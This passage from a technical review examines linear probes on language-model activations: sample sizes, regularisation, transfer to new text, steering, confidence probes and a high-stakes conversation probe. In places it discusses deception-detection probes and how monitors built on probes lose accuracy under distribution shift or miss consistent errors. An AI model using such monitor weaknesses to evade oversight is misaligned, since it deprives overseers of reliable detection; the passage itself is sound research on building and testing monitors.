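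The correction assumes Gaussian noise, so Kanitscheider and colleagues also tested it on recordings of 52 units in a macaque's visual cortex, with 900 presentations of each grating. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 50 to 150 presentations. After all 900, the fitted decoder's training and validation estimates still differed by 9% to 95% of that value.

The distance δs between the two values of s also matters, because the slopes are hard to estimate when δs is small. With N = 50, T = 250 and I = 4, their variance formula gives a standard error of 51% of I for δs = 0.25, 12% for δs = 1 and 7% for δs = 3. But a large δs biases the estimate of local precision if the mean activations follow a curve, as they often do in language models.

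### From 50 neurons to 4,096 activations

The sample covariance can be inverted only if T, the number of examples at each of the two values of s, is greater than (N + 2)/2, where N is the number of dimensions. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions therefore needs more than 2,049 examples per value. At 25 examples per dimension, a cross-validated decoder would need about 100,000 per value to reach 90% of the information. This estimate is only an illustration, because the ratio of 25 comes from simulated visual neurons.

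A standard approximation for Gaussian noise and large N shows why the requirement is so high. If an engineer inserts the sample means and covariance directly into Σ⁻¹f′, the share of the information that the probe recovers on new data is roughly

(1 − N/2T) × d′²/(d′² + 2N/T)

where d′ = δs·√I is the separation that an ideal reader would achieve. The first factor is the loss from errors in the covariance, and the second is the loss from errors in the mean difference. The table applies this to N = 4,096 and d′ = 3.

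| Examples per value of s | Share of the information recovered |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 29,000 | 90% |

The figure of 29,000 is lower than 100,000 mainly because it includes only the examples used to fit the weights. Kanitscheider and colleagues divided their examples into three roughly equal sets for fitting, deciding when to stop fitting, and testing.

Measuring the information takes far less data than fitting a probe to extract it. With 5,000 examples per value, the bias-corrected formula would estimate I in all 4,096 dimensions with a standard error of about 3%, if its assumptions held. A probe fitted to the same examples would recover only half of that information, because fitting it requires accurate estimates of 4,096 weights rather than of a single number.

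### How regularisation reduces the requirement

Engineers regularly fit useful probes with far fewer examples than dimensions. They do it by regularising, which means restricting the weights so that they depend less on chance features of the sample. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the family of directions

w_λ ∝ (S + λ𝟙)⁻¹Δμ

where 𝟙 is the identity matrix. Adding λ to every noise variance limits the weight on directions where the sample happens to contain little noise. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the mean difference. They express λ in units of τ, the average noise variance per dimension.

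They tested this family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B to read whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. For sentiment, they estimated the directions from 1,000 reviews, too few for S to have an inverse. Setting λ near τ gave the best readings, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Under the Gaussian conversion, the covariance adjustment at least doubled the information recovered.

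Too little regularisation is also harmful. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, w_λ approaches, as λ goes to zero, the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where the training examples within each class do not vary. The probe then separates the training data perfectly, as Cacioli's probe fitted its 26 numbers, but new examples do vary in those directions.

The number of examples needed also depends on how many dimensions matter. If all the relevant signal and noise lay in 50 known dimensions, 25 examples per dimension would mean only 1,250 examples per value of s. Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide some evidence that a few dimensions can be enough in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They restricted deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B to a small subset of the principal components of the training activations. On three held-out datasets,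 the restricted probes nearly matched probes trained directly on those datasets.

The difficulty is choosing the components. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read example texts and judge which components reflected deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best achievable result on one dataset, but only 25% on another. Keeping the components with the most variance could discard useful information, as it would in mouse visual cortex.

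### Using a probe under new conditions

Monitors usually face text that differs from their training data. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a formula for the information that a reader fitted under condition A recovers under condition B:

I_AB = (f′_Bᵀw_A)²/(w_AᵀΣ_B w_A), with w_A = Σ_A⁻¹f′_A

The weights w_A come entirely from the old condition. In the numerator, f′_Bᵀw_A is how much the reading changes when s rises by one unit in the new condition, and it shrinks if the activations now represent s along a different direction. The denominator is the variance of the reading under the new noise, which grows if the old weights fail to cancel noise that is common in the new condition.

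In the two-unit example, suppose the noise correlation falls from 0.9 to 0 while f′ stays the same. The covariance-adjusted probe's old weights (1, −0.9) now add the second unit's noise instead of cancelling the first's, so the variance is 1.81 and the probe recovers information of only 0.55. The mean-difference probe still recovers 1. The covariance-adjusted probe is better only while the correlation is above 0.45. If the correlation reversed to −0.9, the old weights would recover information of 0.29, compared with the 5.3 available.

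I_AB can overstate how well a transferred probe works in practice. It assumes that somebody rescales the readings for the new condition, and squaring the numerator hides a reversed sign. Constant offsets also leave I_AB unchanged, but if every message in a new language scored two points higher, a fixed alarm threshold would produce many more false alarms.

The loss can be large in practice. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for a user's intent on 29 datasets, each time training on 28 and testing on the remaining one. Its best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Under the Gaussian conversion, d′ fell from about 4.1 to 2.0, a loss of roughly three quarters of the information. The slopes can also change with prompt format alone. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found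 that mean differences for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions when the prompt format changed.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested a closely related formula on three language models and 24 datasets. They compared each probe with one trained on the new data, using a cosine that weights directions by the new data's covariance. If that covariance is the one within classes, the squared cosine equals cos²φ, the share of the new condition's information that the old probe recovers.

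When the cosine is computed with the total covariance, which also includes the difference between the classes, its relationship with AUROC is nearly linear. This cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still separate the classes in new data equally well, provided they differ only along directions in which the data hardly vary.

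This method requires labelled data from the new condition, so it can't predict failure on text that nobody has collected. It also worked less well when the probe trained on the new data was a mean-difference probe. Ying and colleagues estimate that the classes were more than 20 standard deviations apart on every task. If those figures are uncorrected sample estimates, they are probably too high, because errors in the means and covariance inflate the estimated separation.

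### Reading a concept and moving it

The best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In the two-unit example, a real rise in s moves the mean activations along (1, 0). Adding the reading weights (1, −0.9) would also push the second unit down, which a real change in s does not do.

Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models along the same family of directions, adjusting the strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading were. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, that direction first seemed to steer almost as well as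 the mean difference, but its effect fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's when they read and steered the same texts.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation. The mean difference estimates how activations change with a concept, provided that the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. Training a probe may produce a different direction because that direction detects the concept better.

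Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoided probe weights for this reason. They took activations from a model's written reasoning, inserted them into a prompt for a direct answer, and sorted them by whether the model then answered correctly. They built a direction for each question from the averages of the two groups. Rotating the prompt's last activation vector to that direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. However, building each direction required knowing the question's correct answer, and a single average direction per task gave no improvement.

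Other factors are hard to control. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences for six properties, including evaluation awareness and risk, and found that they mostly reflected a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. The trained probes' directions, by contrast, were nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that each probe had found something specific to its property. This is weak evidence, though, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

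### Whitening and spurious correlations

Most probes are trained with logistic regression, which fits weights that turn activations into class probabilities, usually with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That penalty favours noisy, high-variance directions. If activations vary 100 times as much along one direction as along another, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large on the second direction to get the same variation in its score, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large.

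In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) removed this preference by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in all directions. They hoped this would make probes rely less on spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, most training images of waterbirds have water in the background. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points.

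The evidence for language is weaker. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, words like "not" are a misleading clue to contradiction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require it. Whitening only removes the advantage that high-variance features had, whether or not they are spurious.

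Whitening with the plain sample covariance also failed in their simulations when the number of noise dimensions was close to the number of examples. It greatly magnified directions in which the sample had almost no variance, and the probe used those directions to fit the labels. The 2% in the table for 2,100 examples has the same cause. Holstege and colleagues avoided the problem with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the sample variances to compensate for the limited data.

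### Measuring the information in a language model

No published study seems to have plotted linear Fisher information against the number of units read in a language model. Such a plot would show whether precision keeps improving or levels off as a probe reads more of the residual stream. The closest work is the layer-by-layer analysis of an image network in *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks*.

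The measurement requires many different texts at each of two or more fixed values of s. For example, an experimenter could write 5,000 messages in which an accident endangers 10 people and 5,000 in which it endangers 20, varying the topic, language, length and tone in the same way in both sets. Paraphrasing is an easy way to get more texts, but 20 paraphrases each of 250 messages are not 5,000 independent examples. If all the messages were about construction sites, the estimate of Σ would omit the variation between topics, and the estimate of I would be too high.

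The two sets also have to match in everything except s, because simple differences between prompts can affect what a probe detects. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), probes detected significant differences between types of task at dozens of sites in four of five models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Removing the effects of six prompt features, such as the number of tokens, left no significant sites in any model. On MMLU, a related benchmark, significant differences remained in four of the five models.

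The experimenter would then record activations at one layer and token position, draw random groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and more units, and compute the bias-corrected information for each group. For 1,000 units and d′ = 2, even 1,500 texts per value would give a standard error of about 6%. The experimenter could estimate the ceiling from a plot of 1/I against 1/N, like the one for mouse cortex. Individual units may not be a natural choice in a residual stream, so repeating the analysis with random directions would be worthwhile.

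Several checks would make the result more convincing:

- With the labels shuffled between the two values of s, the estimated information should be close to zero.
- With the noise correlations removed by shuffling, as in the mouse experiment, the information should grow in proportion to N.
- A probe tested on new texts should recover less than the estimated information, and the gap should shrink as T grows.
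- If the experimenter adds a known shift to the activations of one set, the analysis should detect it.

To check how sensitive its adjusted probe was, the benchmark study added a known shift along ten random directions. The probe detected none of the shifts of up to two standard deviations and only five of the ten at four standard deviations. Failing to find a difference with this method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

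Errors in the labels can also limit the measured information. If messages rated 6 for stakes have true values that vary around 6 with a standard deviation of half a point, their activations vary along f′ just as they would with differential correlations. The variance of that error, 0.25, acts as ε, so the measured information can't exceed 1/0.25 = 4, however precisely the model represents the stakes. A quantity the experimenter can set exactly, such as the number of people in danger, is therefore a better starting point than a rating.

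## Internal confidence

Experimenters can choose how many people a test message puts in danger, but they cannot set a model's confidence in the same way. They have to derive confidence labels from the model's own behaviour, and they use three kinds of label.

### What the labels measure

In most studies, a grader marks each of the model's answers right (1) or wrong (0), and a probe learns to predict the mark from the activations. The marks are binary, but a probe trained with cross-entropy learns a graded quantity, the probability that an answer is right given the activations the probe reads.

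Researchers can instead label each question with the model's success rate, the share of many attempts that it gets right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this label for estimating how likely a model is to solve a problem at all. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, which grading a single answer wouldn't reveal.

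Before the model starts to answer, both labels give a probe the same target, because the model's success rate on a question is the best available prediction of whether a randomly sampled answer will be correct. Once an answer exists, the targets differ. If the model gets the question right only 30% of the time, the success-rate target is still 0.3, but an ideal probe for the finished answer's correctness would output 0 or 1.

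The remaining kind of label is the confidence the model states when asked. A probe trained on it predicts what the model will say, including any overconfidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-7B for stated confidence and for success rate. On test data, the probes explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence but only 55% of that in success rate. Stated confidence is probably easier to read because the model computes it, whereas success also depends on facts about the world.

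### The ceiling that labels impose

Let s be the model's success rate on a question. The mark y on one answer has a mean of s and a variance of s(1 − s), so it is a noisy measurement of s. If a probe reads ŝ before the model answers, its expected squared error splits into two parts, as Yang and colleagues prove:

E[(ŝ − y)²] = E[(ŝ − s)²] + E[s(1 − s)]

The left side is the expected Brier score, a common measure of how accurate predicted probabilities are. The last term is label noise, which no probe can reduce.

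Suppose that success rates, s, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The marks then have a total variance of 1/4. Label noise contributes an average of 1/6, and differences in s contribute the remaining 1/12. A perfect reader of s therefore explains one third of the variance in the marks.

AUROC has a similar ceiling. Take two questions with success rates s and s′, where s is the larger. A perfect reader gives the first a higher score. This ranking counts as correct if the first answer is right and the second is wrong, and as an error if the reverse happens. The probabilities of these outcomes are s(1 − s′) and s′(1 − s), which differ by s − s′. Averaging over all pairs gives

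AUROC = 1/2 + E|s − s′| / (4·m(1 − m))

where m is the average success rate. For an even spread, the average difference between two success rates is 1/3 and m is 1/2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Making more attempts at each question increases the share of variance that a reader can explain. With k attempts per question, the label noise falls to 1/(6k), and a perfect reader explains k/(k + 2) of the variance in the measured success rates, which is 83% for 10 attempts and 96% for 50.

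The table shows what happens to these measures if the reader adds Gaussian errors of its own.

| Standard deviation of the reader's error | AUROC against single marks | Variance explained, single marks | Variance explained, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 33% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 30% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 23% | 65% |

A modest AUROC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reading is imprecise. AUROC is also a poor measure of precision here, because an error of 20 percentage points lowers it by only about 0.05. Success rates over many attempts distinguish a precise probe from a rough one much better. Noisy labels are less of a problem for training, because they don't bias the probe and only increase the number of examples it needs.

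The highest AUROC a probe can reach depends heavily on how much the model's success rate varies across questions. If all success rates lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a probe that read them perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.57, but the ceiling would be close to 1 if the model almost always succeeded on some questions and almost always failed on the rest. A difference in a probe's AUROC between two datasets can therefore reflect the datasets more than the probe.

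### Probes and stated confidence on trivia questions

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with the confidence percentages that two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, gave with their answers. The probes were trained on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They read activations at the last token before the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. For Qwen, the probe performed best on validation data at layer 24 of 40.

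The researchers then sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and from three other collections that the probe had not seen. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which they computed by sorting the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, with more weight for bins that held more predictions. The table gives the results for Qwen.

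| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Qwen's stated confidence stayed high on the harder collections, so its calibration error rose as accuracy fell. The probe's readings fell along with accuracy, even though it was trained only on the easiest collection. The probe for Ministral also had better ECE, AUROC and Brier scores than the model's stated confidence on all four collections.

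Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that the linear probe already recovers most of what is easy to extract at that position.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

The probe's low ECE on SimpleQA, 0.075, is weak evidence that it read a signal from the activations, because Qwen gets only 6.6% of those questions right and a monitor that always output zero would have an ECE of 0.066. The AUROC of 0.71 is better evidence.

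The opposite happened when Xi and colleagues applied the trivia probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The probe ranked Qwen's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.40, because its readings were far too low for a model that got 94% of the answers right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045, mostly because Qwen's high confidence happened to match its high accuracy on an easy test. Rescaling could correct the probe's calibration, but it could not improve how well stated confidence ranks the answers.

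How a probe combines tokens can also affect calibration without changing the ranking much. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events from a set of retrieved articles. They trained probes on all 36 layers with three ways of pooling activations over the prompt and reasoning:

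- Mean pooling averages the activations over tokens.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns.
- Covariance pooling multiplies pairs of learned projections at each token and averages the products, which captures how activations vary together over the text.

Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about equally well and were much better calibrated. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that read the text up to the end of the reasoning. On 302 test questions with ten forecasts each, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's advantage on this test was entirely in calibration, since its AUROC was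 0.756 and that of stated confidence was 0.758.

Pooling data from several tasks can make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 90% of one task right and 50% of another, and a monitor reports 70% for every answer. With equally many answers from each task, the pooled ECE is zero, although every reading is off by 20 points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a milder version of this in confidence scores from Claude Sonnet and Gemini on safety-related tasks. Rescaling the scores lowered the pooled ECE, but ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

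Shi and colleagues wanted to use the scores to decide when to take a human's answer instead of the model's. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and a panel of three people would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. But stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and the panel's level of agreement had an AUROC of 0.64. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling and type of human assistance, the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. They also tested probes and other methods that use internal access to the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and none consistently beat the better source. Better calibration alone helped little because choosing between two answers depends on ranking.

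### Reading before and after the answer

Much of what a probe can read about a forecast is already in the model's activations before reasoning begins. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as their chosen probe at the end of the reasoning.

They checked this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by making it answer without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and the average stated confidence per question hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between answers with and without reasoning.

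Forecasting from supplied articles may be unusual in this respect, because more reasoning may not help much when the articles don't contain the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was right about 90% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they did not.

The result is different for mathematics. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they solved factual, logical and mathematical problems from nine datasets. On mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 before the solution to 0.77 after it for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for five open models.

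Kale also trained linear probes on the open models. Both before and after the solution, the probes did better than stated confidence in every domain:

| Domain | Drop in ECE, before | Drop in ECE, after | Gain in AUROC, before | Gain in AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Logic | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Probes that read the activations after the solution were better calibrated in most layers. Calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the last layers.

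Random sampling doesn't limit the AUROC of these probes, because Kale had the models always choose the most probable token. Each question then has one fixed answer and a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, so a perfect predictor that sees only the prompt could reach an AUROC of 1. A probe that scores lower is missing something that the model's later computation will determine. Predicting the result exactly could require doing most of that computation, which a linear probe can't do.

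### How much one reading is worth

The regression by Miao and Ungar shows how much of a probe's error comes from label noise. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on each question over 50 attempts. The probe read the last token of a prompt that asked for an answer without mentioning confidence. At layer 21, its readings correlated at 0.80 with binned success rates. Across all layers, the probe explained at most 55% of the variance on the test set.

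If the true success rates were spread evenly, a perfect probe would have explained 96% of the variance in the labels, so label noise would account for only 4 of the 45 missing percentage points. The actual probe would capture 57% of the variance in the true success rates, and its errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. A reading of 0.6 could easily come from a question with a success rate of 0.4 or 0.8.

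This precision can also be expressed in terms of graded attempts. Using the mark from a single attempt, 0 or 1, to estimate the model's true success rate s on a question gives an average squared error of E[s(1 − s)]. Yang and colleagues compared this error with that of linear probes that read the last token of the question. They measured the true success rates over 100 attempts per question.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Squared error of one graded attempt | Squared error of the probe |
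|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.022 |

A probe reading therefore predicted about as well as one graded attempt, and it was available before the model had written anything. The probe was much better than a single grade at predicting whether at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. Qwen3-8B's probe had a squared error of 0.013 on that task, compared with 0.154 for a single grade. The single grade did worse because a grade of 0 implies that every further attempt will fail.

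Xi and colleagues report similar figures for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA's training questions. A single probe reading estimated the success rate with a root mean squared error of 0.229, and a single mark with an error of 0.239. Averaging ten marks reduced their error to 0.077, about as much as expected for independent errors. Averaging the probe's readings on ten sampled answers reduced its error only to 0.187.

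Averaging the readings helps so little because they share most of their error. If each reading's error is the sum of a part common to all readings of that question and an independent part, these figures imply a common part of about 0.18. Averaging more samples would not reduce the error below that. The common part has the same effect as differential correlations, which limit the precision of an average over neurons.

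Success rates on real questions can be far from evenly spread. In the same data, the squared error of one mark is 0.239², or 0.057, whereas an even spread would give 0.167, so most success rates must have been close to 0 or 1. With an average accuracy of around 72%, a probe that read the success rate perfectly would explain about 70% of the variance in single marks, compared with a third under an even spread. The TriviaQA probe could reach an AUROC of 0.95 partly for this reason and partly because it read the reasoning behind each answer.

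### Do models know more than they say?

Several of these papers conclude that a model's activations contain better information about its reliability than its stated confidence does. Part of the evidence comes from an uneven comparison, because the probes were trained on thousands of graded answers while the models stated their confidence without such feedback.

A fairer test uses the same graded answers to correct the stated figures. Isotonic regression does this by replacing each stated figure with the accuracy observed around it, while never giving a higher figure a lower replacement. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, it reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. The probe's better calibration on familiar questions was therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge.

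The correction couldn't improve the ranking, so the AUROC stayed at 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the probe. It also transferred poorly to the other three collections, where the average ECE was 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. For this model, the activations contained information that the stated figures lacked.

The same test gives different results for other models. Yang and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence on seven datasets, with and without correction by isotonic regression. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the probe had the lowest squared error on all seven. For gpt-oss-20b, uncorrected stated confidence beat the probe on five datasets, and corrected stated confidence beat it on six and tied on the seventh. The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-20b can reason about a question before stating a figure, while the probe used only activations from the end of the question.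 Even so, nothing in these results suggests that gpt-oss-20b had a better internal estimate than the one it stated.

The forecasting model's stated probabilities also ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did. Another signal from the outputs came close. Sarfati and colleagues made the larger forecaster answer without reasoning and measured how widely its probabilities were spread over candidate answers. The model was later right on 56% of questions in the third with the narrowest spread, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third with the widest. Used as a crude three-level score, these groups give an AUROC of about 0.71 without access to activations.

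They found larger gaps in two other models. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 and that of stated confidence was 0.69. The gap remained after they excluded cases in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning, which the probe could have picked up. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gap was similar at first (0.77 versus 0.67). After they excluded cases in which the reasoning already contained a draft answer, it fell to 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

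### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar offer a geometric explanation for such gaps. Their probes for success rate and for stated confidence had almost perpendicular weights in every layer, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

Perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this. Suppose two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across questions. If one probe reads only the first unit and another reads only the second, their weights are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between the readings would be a better measure, for the same reason that a covariance-weighted cosine predicts a probe's transfer much better than an ordinary cosine does.

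Their steering results are stronger evidence that the model uses a direction for stated confidence. They built this direction from the difference between activations that led to high and low stated confidence on the same question. Adding it to Mistral-7B's activations with different signs and strengths moved the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. No comparable result shows that the success-rate direction affects the model's output.

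*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a correctness probe to adjust a model's stated confidence. Qwen3-4B answered mathematics problems and then output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident. It output "yes" 97.5% of the time. A probe at layer 18 used the activations on the fixed text just before that word to estimate whether a "yes" would be wrong. When the estimate exceeded 0.5, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads in layers 19 to 22.

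This adjustment turned 82% of the unwarranted yeses into noes, along with 11% of the warranted ones. The AUROC of the model's probability of saying yes rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The effect was smaller on Gemma3-4B, where the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.82.

The experiment shows that information about correctness is present just before the model states its confidence, in a form that can change the stated confidence. It doesn't show that the unmodified model already contained an estimate of its own correctness that its stated confidence failed to reflect. Li and colleagues trained both the probe and the rescaling on graded answers, so the improvement could come entirely from those grades and the probe's ability to generalise from them.

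### A confidence the model holds, or signs of a hard question

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct from the kind of question asked, without reading any internal estimate of the answer's correctness. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about capital cities, for example, and a probe could learn differences like this from the activations, as a text classifier learns them from words.

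Comparing answers to the same question removes this effect, because the difficulty is the same for every answer. Xi and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-14B had answered both correctly and incorrectly over ten attempts, and measured how often the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The AUROC was only 0.65 across the four collections. Scores based only on the question's success rate would give an AUROC of 0.5, so the probe had some information about the particular answer. But scoring each answer by how often the model gave it worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.64. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

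Most of the probe's overall AUROC therefore comes from telling questions apart. This is fine if the target is the success rate, which by definition measures how hard a question is for this model. It is a problem if the probe only detects what makes questions hard for everyone, because then it would miss cases where this model is unusually weak or strong.

Some controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. On TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a predictor that used the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. On the other collections, the probe reached 0.81 and the predictor 0.70. Sarfati and colleagues also found that probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but the probes could still be reading a general sense of difficulty.

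A more direct control would be to train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations to predict the first model's marks. If this probe did equally well, the original probe's reading would reflect how difficult the questions are in general. Better predictions from the first model's own activations would be evidence of something specific to that model, especially on questions where the two models' success rates differ.

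Changing the evidence for a single question tests whether a probe's reading reflects more than a fixed property of the question. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from forecasting prompts, or added a false one, and compared the change in an attention probe's reading with the change in the model's stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 of the removal cases, the stated probability changed noticeably but the written reasoning did not, and the directions still agreed 79% of the time. The probe was sensitive to the same evidence as the model's forecast, but removing a useful article also makes a question harder for any reader, so a probe that tracked only difficulty might behave similarly.

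Xi and colleagues also trained a model to state the probe's score as its confidence. They took Qwen3-14B's own answers to trivia questions, replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited answers. On the three unfamiliar collections, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.11, and its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.78.

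Although measured success rates were more accurate labels, training on them worked less well, with an ECE of 0.23. The researchers suggest that the model can learn to report the probe's scores because they depend only on information in its activations, whereas measured success rates also include variation that the activations don't reveal and that the model can only memorise question by question. The researchers tested part of this explanation by reordering the measured labels to match the ranking of the probe's scores, which closed about 70% of the gap in ECE.

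This supports the idea that the model has access to what the probe reads. But scores from a general judge of difficulty might also be easier to learn than measured success rates because they too would follow regular patterns in the questions.

Consistent mistakes help show whether a probe tracks a model's confidence or its correctness. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the average probe reading was still 0.67. A probe that tracked correctness would have given these answers low scores, so the high reading suggests that this probe tracks something close to the model's own confidence. A monitor built on such a probe can catch many of a model's guesses, but it will tend to miss the errors that the model makes most consistently.

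## Estimated risk in conversations

Researchers can label confidence by grading a model's answers, but labels for the risk in a conversation depend on someone's judgement and definition of risk. McKenzie and colleagues count any potential for serious real-world consequences, whereas Kramár and colleagues look only for requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Both teams trained their probes on yes-or-no labels, so a high score could mean that the risk is high or just that the case is clear-cut.

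### The high-stakes probe

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic messages. They asked GPT-4o for pairs of situations with the same topic, kind of people and kind of impact, but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students either discover that a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste into the sea or try to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping paired messages similar in length, tone and language. The final set had about 8,000 messages in English, Hindi, German and French.

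The researchers filtered out messages containing the most revealing words to stop the probe from relying on them, but this only partly worked. A classifier based on word counts labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, and phrases like "minor wound" sometimes misled the probe in high-stakes situations.

The probe reads the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, where each token has 8,192 activations. The test data came from six other collections, including doctors' reports, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of 8- to 12-billion-parameter language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught about 43% of high-stakes messages, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor.

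The probe's main advantage is that it requires little computation. Once Llama-3.3-70B has computed its activations, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

Training the probe on even a few labelled examples from the setting where it will be used helps a lot. Adding 32 examples improved AUROC, and with more, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

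### Degree of risk or strength of evidence

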